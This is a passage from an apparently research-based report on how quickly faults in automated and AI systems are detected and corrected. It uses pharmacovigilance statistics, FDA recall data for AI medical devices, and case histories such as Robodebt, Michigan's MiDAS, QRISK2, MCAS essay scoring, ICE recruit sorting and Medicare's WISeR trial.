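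The advantage may be greatest when a drug is new. Hochberg, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Systematic investigation of time windows for adverse event data mining*, studied FDA reports on 27 drugs from 2001 to 2005. Flags in a drug's first year on the market came an average of 800 days before a publication about the same reaction, but by the fourth year there was no lead. Part of this decline may come from comparing flags with publications. Little besides trial results is published about a drug before it goes on sale, so a flag in the first year is almost bound to come first. By the fourth year, doctors have had time to publish many of the reactions that the reports could reveal.

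According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, the share of flags that turn out to be right also declines as a drug ages, because unrelated reports accumulate as its use spreads to more varied patients. The paper cites a comparison across several databases in which no algorithm was consistently the best, and those that caught more true signals often raised more false ones. A European research project came to a similar view, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*. Organisations can choose whichever statistic is easiest to use and interpret. The threshold needs more thought, because a lower one gives earlier warnings but also more of them to check.

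All these tests assume that someone would have acted on the flag. The WHO data give reason to doubt this because the median signal appeared in print six years after the reports first became disproportionate. Many published patterns also get no follow-up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for later research on 56 suspected new reactions and found no study confirming any of them. For one of the reactions, a later study had found no association. The time gained in retrospective tests is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the time a regulator would have saved.

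### Comparing groups of people

A system may treat most people correctly but fail one group. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find such a group by comparing its share of the reports with its share of all the people who have dealt with the system. Unlike an ordinary disproportionality analysis, this method requires knowing the make-up of that population.

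Write μ for the group's share of reports and μ₀ for its share of the population. For a chosen factor β, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that

μ < β × μ₀

in favour of μ > β × μ₀. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

The group may be over-represented because the system harms it more, or because it sends more reports for each harm. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers harm. All reports count, including those from people who were not harmed. It follows that

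μ/μ₀ = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall ratio)

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the over-representation is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the overall one, then the relative risk is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25,

relative risk ≥ 1.75/1.25 = 1.4

So the system harms this group at least 40% more often than average, if the assumption about reporting holds.

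Nobody can check that assumption from the reports alone. In the earlier bank example, two equally large groups suffered equally, but one sent 20 reports and the other sent eight. The first group makes up half the applicants but sent 71% of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.43. Someone who assumed that b was at most 1.25 would conclude that the first group's relative risk was at least 1.14, although it is actually 1.

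Mistaken complaints cause the opposite problem. The invented benefits agency receives about one mistaken complaint a day and one correct complaint every 40 days. Suppose people with irregular earnings are 10% of claimants, suffer all the wrong decisions, and make mistaken complaints as often as everyone else. Their relative risk is 10, but they send only about 12% of the complaints, so their over-representation is only 1.2. The bound still holds, but it is too weak to show how badly the system treats them. Rechecking the complaints first and testing only the correct ones would make the group stand out far more.

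Staff would want to repeat the test after every report, but an ordinary test repeated often enough will eventually give a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use tests that limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group, however often somebody looks. One of them works like a series of bets. Take a group that makes up 10% of the population, with β set to 2, so that the hypothesis puts its share of reports below 20%. An imaginary fund might grow by 40% whenever a report comes from the group and shrink by 10% whenever one does not. At a share of exactly 20% the bet is fair, since

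0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

and at a lower share the fund loses money on average. A very large fund is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the fund has to reach 290 times its starting value. If 35% of reports really came from the group, that would take about 115 reports. The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as it goes along.

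### Vaccine reports and simulated mortgage complaints

The first experiment used real reports. Dai and colleagues took American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination and ran the tests in the order in which the reports had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The betting test flagged two groups of young men and boys:

| Over-representation tested (β) | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
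| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The older group came first, at least partly because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Later studies confirmed that young men ran the highest risk, and the test might have found this with less data than those studies used. But the test requires someone to choose an illness in advance, and the researchers chose myocarditis already knowing that it was the right one. The test also doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. If young men get myocarditis more often than other people anyway, they will be over-represented among the reports even if the vaccine is harmless.

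The second experiment used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the complaints. Journalists had already found racial disparities in the data. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders, divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted as a harm any refusal of an applicant whose debts were low relative to income. They then tried different patterns of complaint among refused applicants. In one, 90% of those with healthy finances complained, falling to 10% of those with the weakest. In another, everyone complained, and in the last the financially healthy complained least. For each pattern they ran the betting test on 100 random orderings of the complaints. The figures are the average number of reports before the first flag, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets:

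| β | Healthy applicants complain most | Everyone complains | Healthy applicants complain least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

On average, the test found groups that the lenders really had refused more often, even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. A stricter β made the test much slower, and in one of the 300 runs with β at 1.8, it had flagged no group after 40,000 reports. The benefits agency gets about one complaint a day, so collecting even 638 would take about 20 months.

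A faster test, whose guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, sometimes did badly. With β at 1.6 and healthy applicants complaining least, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Its other results were much better, ranging from 1.47 to 1.74, but a regulator wouldn't know in advance which situation it was in.

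The simulation also shows that the assumption about reporting can easily fail. Even when everyone complained, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average, because more of its refused applicants had weak finances and their complaints counted as reports without a harm. In the most favourable pattern, the highest ratio was 1.4 times the average, still above the 1.25 in the worked example.

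### Reports on real AI systems

There seems to be no published disproportionality analysis of reports on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database would be a poor source for one. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) attributes 39 incidents to Tesla, 36 to Facebook and 28 to Google, and lists the deployer of another 23 as unknown. Because these counts are by company rather than by system, an analysis of them would probably pick up differences between the companies' businesses, such as Tesla's incidents being disproportionately about cars. The same paper warns that people classify incidents by hand and inconsistently, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

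Medical devices are a better place to start, because the FDA's database of device reports, MAUDE, records the product's name and a code for the problem. By August 2024 the agency had authorised 950 devices that use AI, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which questions how well MAUDE captures the problems specific to them. The number of reports is small. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described harm, and notes that such reports don't give a reliable rate of harm.

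*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* comes closest to the method. It sorts reports on AI devices into 27 broad kinds of problem, one of them for software, and records whether each device had any report of each kind. A two-by-two table needs counts, but an analyst could get them from the same reports. Compared with all medical devices, a program that reads scans would stand out for software problems simply because it is software. Comparing it with other programs that read the same kind of scan would be more useful, but would still miss a fault common to all of them.

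## What recalls of AI medical devices show

To measure how long faults last, researchers need dates as well as reports. In the United States, the FDA publishes the date it authorised each AI medical device and the date of any recall. Its list now holds about 1,600 devices, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). These records are probably the largest systematic source of both dates for AI products. Europe has no comparable public list of AI devices, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

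The FDA does not intend its list of AI-enabled devices to be exhaustive, and the agency regulates only some of the AI used in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Nearly all the devices on the list came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually doesn't have to test it on patients.

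### How device reports and recalls work

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to the FDA. For manufacturers, these are deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic and colleagues, says that most of these reports are 30-day reports, and that five-day reports are for cases where someone must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Anyone else may report voluntarily. The reports go into MAUDE, which the FDA planned to replace in May 2026 with the same new system that holds its drug reports. The change does not affect what companies must submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

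In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers in violation of the law and would otherwise take legal action against. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, note that companies normally start recalls themselves and that the FDA rarely has to order one. Because a correction is enough, many recalls leave the device in use, for example with a software patch. The lowest class of recall covers faults that are unlikely to cause any health problem.

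### Counting recalls or counting devices

Two studies matched the FDA's list to its recall records and described the timing differently: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and colleagues, June 2026). The second study used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had already described.

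| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices on the list | 950 | 903 |
| Recall data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Unit of counting | Each pairing of a recall number with a device | Each device, once |
| Total counted | 182 | 43 |
| Timing | 43.4% within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval (middle half 263–1,092) |

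Devices that are recalled repeatedly have a large influence on recall totals. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 113 recalls of 40 devices. One device accounted for 27 of those recalls, and six devices accounted for 67. The share of recalls that happen early can therefore differ from the share of devices that are recalled early. If one device is recalled three times in its first year and another is recalled once in its third year, three of the four recalls came within a year, but only one of the two devices had a recall that early.

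A single fault can also appear several times. Lin and colleagues list two devices recalled because lubricating grease could leave dots or lines on head images. The descriptions are identical, so this was presumably one fault in two models. The 182 events therefore represent fewer than 182 separate faults, and a researcher measuring how long faults last would first have to group the events by fault.

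Lee and colleagues say that their 43.4% is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may come from right truncation, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But they also used a method that allows for how long each device has been on the market, and estimated that 96.6% of devices go one year without a recall, 93.5% go three years and 91.8% go five. So about 8.2% of devices have a recall within five years, two fifths of them in the first year. If recalls don't become more frequent as devices age, half of the five-year total is reached between 12 and 18 months after clearance. This is close to Ren and colleagues' median, so short follow-up doesn't fully explain the early recalls. Neither figure covers faults that take more than five years to surface.

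### Validation before approval

Devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often in Lee and colleagues' analysis. Their odds of having any recall were 2.8 times those of other devices (95% range 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with about two for the rest.

Testing on patients' data plausibly finds faults before a device goes on sale, but the lower recall rate among validated devices may also partly reflect the difference between software and machines. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine hardware with software and 2.1% of those that are purely software. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. If scanners and other machines more often reach the market without a new clinical study, some of the apparent benefit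 of validation would come from validated devices being less likely to include hardware that can break.

Ren and colleagues did include hardware in their model. Their results are hazard ratios, which compare how likely two kinds of device are to have a recall at any given time, if neither has had one yet:

| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and software, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
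| Safety notice in Europe but no US report | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Safety notice in Europe and a US report | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| Usage problem in a report or notice | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Report or notice with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| No information on whether there was a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

The intervals are wide because only 43 devices had a recall and the model had more than 30 candidate factors. Four of the six intervals include 1, the ratio that represents no difference in risk. Ren and colleagues used a fairly lenient test, treating a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that its ratio was above 1.

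Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have had a recall as those with one (7.8% against 2.6%). In the model, a typical device with no reports or notices had an estimated 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost entirely. The statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, so it may understate the difference. Still, the evidence that validation prevents recalls is much weaker than the odds ratio of 2.8 suggests.

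Many of the studies are also small. Lin and colleagues found a median sample of 300 people among the devices that reported one. By the rule of three, a study of that size that finds no errors still can't rule out an error rate of one in 100 patients.

A recall also requires somebody to find the fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in their study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell more units, make more hardware, or have better systems for finding faults and admitting them. A low recall rate could mean that a company makes good devices or that it rarely checks them.

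### Recalls with no matching report

Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had neither a report in MAUDE nor a safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. Ren and colleagues matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they could have missed a report filed under a slightly different name. If the matching was right, about half of the recalls began with something other than a public report.

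Lin and colleagues linked records by FDA submission number and found no US report for 26 of their 40 recalled devices (65%). Leaving out the European notices, the equivalent figure for Ren and colleagues is 29 of 43 (67%). Since the two methods give such similar results, misspelt or altered names are probably not the main reason no reports were found.

Matching by submission number can fail too, because a manufacturer may receive a new clearance each time it updates a product, and hospital staff may report a problem under an older version's number. The total number of reports also depends heavily on how researchers match them to devices. Lin and colleagues linked 489 reports to 691 devices up to November 2024, whereas Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to 823 devices up to the end of 2023. Babic and colleagues had a somewhat longer list of devices, but that hardly seems enough to explain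 the difference.

Even perfect matching would find no report for some recalls. Lin and colleagues' examples include missing precautionary statements on a label and poor documentation of quality procedures, neither of which has to involve an event that a hospital would notice. A manufacturer may also find a fault in its own tests, or hear from customers about a problem too minor to report to the FDA. Many of the 22 faults were probably found in these ways, but the number is uncertain. A researcher could find out more by reading the 22 recall notices and searching MAUDE for every earlier version of each device.

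A matching report also does not show that the report led to the recall, because Ren and colleagues recorded whether a device ever had a report or notice, and some may have come after the recall. A European safety notice is a manufacturer's announcement of a corrective action, so it may just announce the same recall in Europe. The high hazard ratio for these notices is therefore less informative than it looks. Only 14 of the 43 devices had any US report, so if the matching was complete, public reports can have prompted at most a third of the recalls.

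### What caused the faults

Chen and colleagues compared the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices with those of other 510(k) devices:

| Cause | AI devices | Software-related devices | All other 510(k) devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| User error | 1% | 1% | 1% |

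Manufacturers report most of the recall causes, and the FDA checks whether their reasoning makes sense. The "software design" category covers ordinary programming mistakes as well as faults in a trained model. The large share of recalls still under investigation may mean that AI faults are harder to explain, or only that these recalls are more recent.

Ren and colleagues write that use-related problems triggered recalls most often. But they took the type of problem from reports and notices about each device, and these may not concern the fault that led to the recall. In Chen and colleagues' data, manufacturers blamed user error for two of 162 recalls.

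Many recalls of AI medical devices have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' examples from 40 recalled devices include a weak battery, a probe handle that could crack, and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. At least nine of the 40 devices appear to have had mechanical or electrical faults. Others had software faults that could occur in any program, such as a failure to start promptly. One of the few faults that sound like a trained model's error was a device's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment.

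Individual reports also often leave the AI's part unclear. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% of the events in 266 earlier reports on machine-learning devices involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. A poor scan can lead to a wrong answer from a sound algorithm, so even a report of a wrong answer often doesn't establish whether the algorithm failed.

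According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes are suing and say the AI contributed. The system's present owner says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but without the number of operations nobody can tell how much of it comes from wider use.

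Manufacturers sometimes investigate reported errors in their own devices. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result had been wrong. According to Babic and colleagues, HeartFlow attributed the error to one of its analysts, not the software. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and told Reuters that only one was a real miss. An outsider would need the original recordings and the same software version to check such conclusions.

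The HeartFlow error was discovered because the patient's symptoms returned. For most recalls, the published analyses do not show whether a patient, a doctor or the company's staff found the fault. Chen and colleagues note that the public databases lack detail on manufacturers' internal checks. In the 266 reports, 4% of events were near misses in which a user recognised the danger and intervened, but this figure does not show who usually finds a persistent fault.

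### From approval to recall

The 458 days are counted from clearance, so this interval may be longer or shorter than the detection lag. It would be longer if a device was cleared months before the first patient used it, or if a later update introduced the fault. Chen and colleagues traced 7% of AI recalls to changes of some kind, but the many faults in software design probably existed from the start. The interval would be shorter than the lag if a new version inherited a fault from an older one, because counting from the new version's clearance would miss years in which the fault was already affecting patients.

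Somebody usually recognises a fault before the recall begins, and the time the company then needs to investigate and decide what to do is part of correction lag. MAUDE might help to date the first sign of trouble, but the event date was missing from 32% of the reports on AI devices that Babic and colleagues examined, compared with 22% for devices in general. Harm may also continue after a recall starts. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59.3%) were unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. Some of the devices may already have been repaired while the paperwork remained open.

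A device that has never been recalled may still have a fault that nobody has noticed. Companies can also fix a fault through a software update that they don't label as a recall, and Lee and colleagues' data exclude such updates. Babic and colleagues describe a kind of error that individual reports would be unlikely to reveal. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. No single estimate is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may be healthy. To detect the error, someone has to compare the estimates for the whole group with the number of patients who had the disease.

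The record also contains little about generative AI, which accounted for only two of the 691 devices in Lin and colleagues' study. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for advice on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

The median of 458 days is hard to compare with the ten years from launch to withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960, because those drugs had decades in which a late harm could surface and a withdrawal is a much more drastic step than most recalls. Doernberg and colleagues' study of FDA safety actions, which include warnings, allows a closer comparison. Among newer drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action was 1.8 years, compared with 12 to 18 months for AI devices over the same period. This smaller gap does not prove that people detect AI faults faster, because a machine's failure to start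 is obvious on the first day, while a drug may take months to damage the liver.

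## Case histories of wrong automated decisions

Recall records show when a device went on sale and when it was recalled, but rarely who found the fault or what people knew beforehand. Inquiries, audits and public records requests provide that history for a few automated decision systems. Of the six cases here, three lasted for years and two for a few months at most. The sixth, an AI-assisted trial in Medicare, is still running.

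### A debt scheme with a known legal flaw

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's benefits with their tax records and demanded repayment from those who appeared to have been overpaid. Benefits legally depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme took total earnings for a longer period and spread them evenly, a method known as income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her earnings look like A$500 a fortnight all year. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid income and owes money.

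The scheme used arithmetic, with no machine learning, and an official could see the flaw on paper. The Department of Human Services set out its main features in June 2014. That November, David Mason, an acting director at the separate Department of Social Services, wrote in an email that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Social Services also obtained legal advice to the same effect. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers, the later public inquiry found no evidence that Human Services heard of this advice at the time. But on 16 January 2015, Human Services sent its minister a brief that mentioned a possible need to change the law.

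The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the pilot to April 2015 and the end of averaging as the sole basis for a debt to November 2019. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* gives July 2015 as the start, presumably leaving out the pilot. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government still kept it going for almost three more years. Claimants filed a class action in the month it stopped. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

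The date when anyone detected this error is hard to pin down. If Mason counts as someone able to act, detection came five months before onset, and all 55 months of the scheme were correction lag. But Mason worked in a different department and could do little more than refuse support. The January brief reached the responsible minister, though it described only a potential legal problem. Counting from the public criticism of late 2016 gives a detection lag of about 20 months and a correction lag of about 35. I would put more weight on the earlier dates, but the correction lag is longer than the detection lag whichever date is used.

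### Fraud accusations in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. It went live in October 2013 and appears to have applied programmed rules instead of learning from data. The state's technology department described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). In some cases the system approved a benefit, paid it, reversed its approval, and accused the recipient of fraud.

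A state review of some of the unemployment fraud accusations from Michigan's MiDAS system found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review, finished in 2017, covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Charette (2018), in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000.

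The error rate was so high that almost any check would have revealed the problem, since a random sample of ten accusations would have included eight or nine wrong ones on average. The agency also had a reason to check, because fraud claims jumped as soon as the system started, according to The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*.

The Detroit Free Press later obtained records that point to a data-import fault, which often led the system to accuse people on incomplete information. Government Technology, which carried the story, says officials should have known of the data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped running the system unsupervised. So the agency had the information within about ten months of launch and took at least another twelve to act. Officials may not have recognized the problem that early, however,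 and it remains uncertain when a manager first understood it.

A shortage of complaints can't explain the delay. The system made about 94 accusations a day, and judging by the reversals, about 80 of them were wrong. If only one in 200 wrongly accused people complained, the rate we guessed for the invented benefits agency, the third complaint would still have arrived in about a week. Nearly all of the 22 months would then be processing time, d in the formula for detection lag.

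The public learned of the errors mainly from the people affected. By April 2016 the local television station FOX 17 (2016) had spent about a year reporting on innocent people whom the system had accused and fined tens of thousands of dollars. The state's Auditor General documented the failure in critical reports in February and April 2016, but these came too late to shorten it. The agency had said months earlier that employees would start to double-check the findings.

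### Heart-risk scores in English GP practices

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and GPs use it to help decide whom to offer statins. It is a statistical model, simple by current standards, that doctors and academics developed from patient data. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, a patient records system. The formula worked properly elsewhere, but SystmOne filled it in incorrectly because some clinical codes were missing and others did not translate correctly between two coding systems, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). If the code for an illness fails to carry over, the calculator treats the patient as not having it.

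TPP identified the error in April 2016, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), and alerted GPs on 29 April. Its first notice covered only scores since October 2015, but the company later said some of the faults dated from 2009. Those faults went undetected for 6.25 to 7.25 years, depending on when in 2009 they began.

The error may have been recognised before April 2016. GP leaders told the magazine Pulse that pop-up messages had warned for some months before then that the calculator might be inaccurate. It nevertheless stayed available until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) directed TPP to disable it. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the regulator planned to investigate whether the tool should have stayed active so long after the first problems came to light.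 TPP had fixed the calculator by 9 June.

The errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices. Most scores changed little, and MHRA (2016) called the overall risk to patients low. The mistake mattered most when it moved someone across a treatment threshold. Since 2014 the guidance had been to offer statins to patients with a ten-year risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough, so a patient wrongly scored at 8% instead of 12% could go without an offer of treatment.

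No patient could have noticed the fault, and a doctor could not have learned of it from a patient's later heart attack, since some people with a correct score of 8% also have heart attacks. In *In full*, a letter from NHS England to practices, Geddes explains that a GP who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand got a correct score. Anyone who had compared the scores before and after doing this for a few dozen varied patients might have found the fault in an afternoon, at any time since 2009. Some GPs may have seen a difference and put it down to a typing mistake.

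Reviewing past patients took much longer than fixing the software. Practices had until 31 October 2017, almost 17 months after the fix, to start any treatment that affected patients needed. The new scores used current records, so a score could differ from the original because of the old error or because the patient had since grown older or fallen ill. For patients already taking statins, nobody could tell what their score would have been without the drug.

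### Misscored essays and missorted recruits

Two cases from 2025 were much shorter. Massachusetts uses an AI system, set up with examples scored by people, to score essays in its MCAS school tests. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays received wrong scores that year because of what the state called a temporary technical issue, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. The report lists one or two affected students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district, so the figures can't all be right.

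In mid-July a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. The district reread three essays and found that one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third was zero out of seven when it should have been six. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the state says it resolved the problem in early August.

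The state has not said when the fault began, but the essays came from that year's tests, so it was probably a few months old at most. It is also unclear when the state learned of it. The education department says districts raised the problem during a period set aside for reporting discrepancies, and Lowell's assistant superintendent says mid-July fell within that period. But Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists the period as 6 to 11 August. Either people used the term loosely or the teacher's concern took about three weeks to reach someone who could act on it.

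A person also scores 10% of the essays as a check on the AI. If the state picks these at random, the check should have included about 140 of the wrong scores. They may have gone unnoticed because they made up fewer than one in 500 of the 75,000 essays checked, and two markers can easily differ by a point. A zero that should have been a six is harder to mistake for ordinary disagreement, but someone would have to look at the largest differences individually to notice it, because so few errors would barely change an average across all the essays.

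The teacher had an advantage over most people affected by automated decisions, because the state gives schools many of the essays along with the scores. For 2025 it released all the high school essays and about half the essays from grades 3 to 8, according to the Office of Student Assessment Services' *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025). The same training slides list essays as "hand-scored", so a teacher who relied on them would not have known that AI was involved, but could still see that the score was wrong.

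US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort applicants during a hiring drive. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, while the rest were supposed to take an eight-week course at the agency's academy. The tool put people in the experienced group if their résumé contained the word "officer", so the group included compliance officers and people who only hoped to become ICE officers. Two officials described the error anonymously in NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices*.

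They said ICE identified the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive, and began reviewing résumés by hand. The Department of Homeland Security said about 200 hires were affected and that none had carried out enforcement duties without appropriate training. Neither they nor the department said who noticed the error.

The date the error began is known only approximately. The hiring campaign began on 29 July 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), so mid-autumn would be closer to three months into it than one. ICE may have started using the tool later, or the officials may have counted from a later date. A lag of one to three months fits both accounts. The case is also weak evidence about AI in particular, since an ordinary keyword search could have made the same mistake.

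### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-state trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in those states now need advance approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI and receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

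Most of what is known about the trial's problems comes from a lawsuit by the digital rights group EFF, which released about 1,000 pages of the agency's records in September 2026. More than 800 further pages followed on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

About a month before the trial began, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS had decided not to delay the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio nevertheless complained in March of waits lasting weeks.

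Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about their performance. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters:

| Date in 2026 | Contractor | Problem that CMS raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working by an extended deadline of 5 February |
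| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to patients or doctors |
| 17 March | Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusal that "raise questions" |

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late and hurried start, and said the technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

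CMS found the late decisions quickly. The oldest of Genzeon's 459 cases dated from mid-January, so the agency wrote about them within about three weeks of that case's deadline. Counting overdue letters requires only the dates. The delays did not end at once, though, and one status report mentions a request that went unanswered for 83 days.

It is much less clear whether the companies refused people wrongly. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate justifies rereading the files, but it could also mean that many requests did not meet Medicare's rules, which the trial is supposed to find out. The letters do not show how individual patients fared, and the released records reveal little about what the AI recommended or how often reviewers disagreed with it.

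CMS says that clinicians, not software, decide when to recommend against payment, and that the WISeR trial does not change what Medicare covers, according to the Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). EFF responds that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them. Both could be true, since a clinician may sign every refusal and still rarely depart from what the software suggests. CMS could settle much of this by having clinicians who have not seen the AI's recommendations review a random sample of refusals.

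The contractors have a financial reason not to look for wrong refusals. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but most refusals are never appealed. Poor quality scores reduce their pay by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything could hide wrong approvals, because a patient approved for an unnecessary treatment is unlikely to complain.

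### Time without knowledge and time after a warning

The dates vary a good deal in quality. An asterisk marks those that are uncertain or known only within limits:

| Case | Onset | First known internal warning | First known outside complaint | Recognition | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | April 2015 | November 2014 | By end of 2016* | Between November 2014 and end of 2016* | November 2019 |
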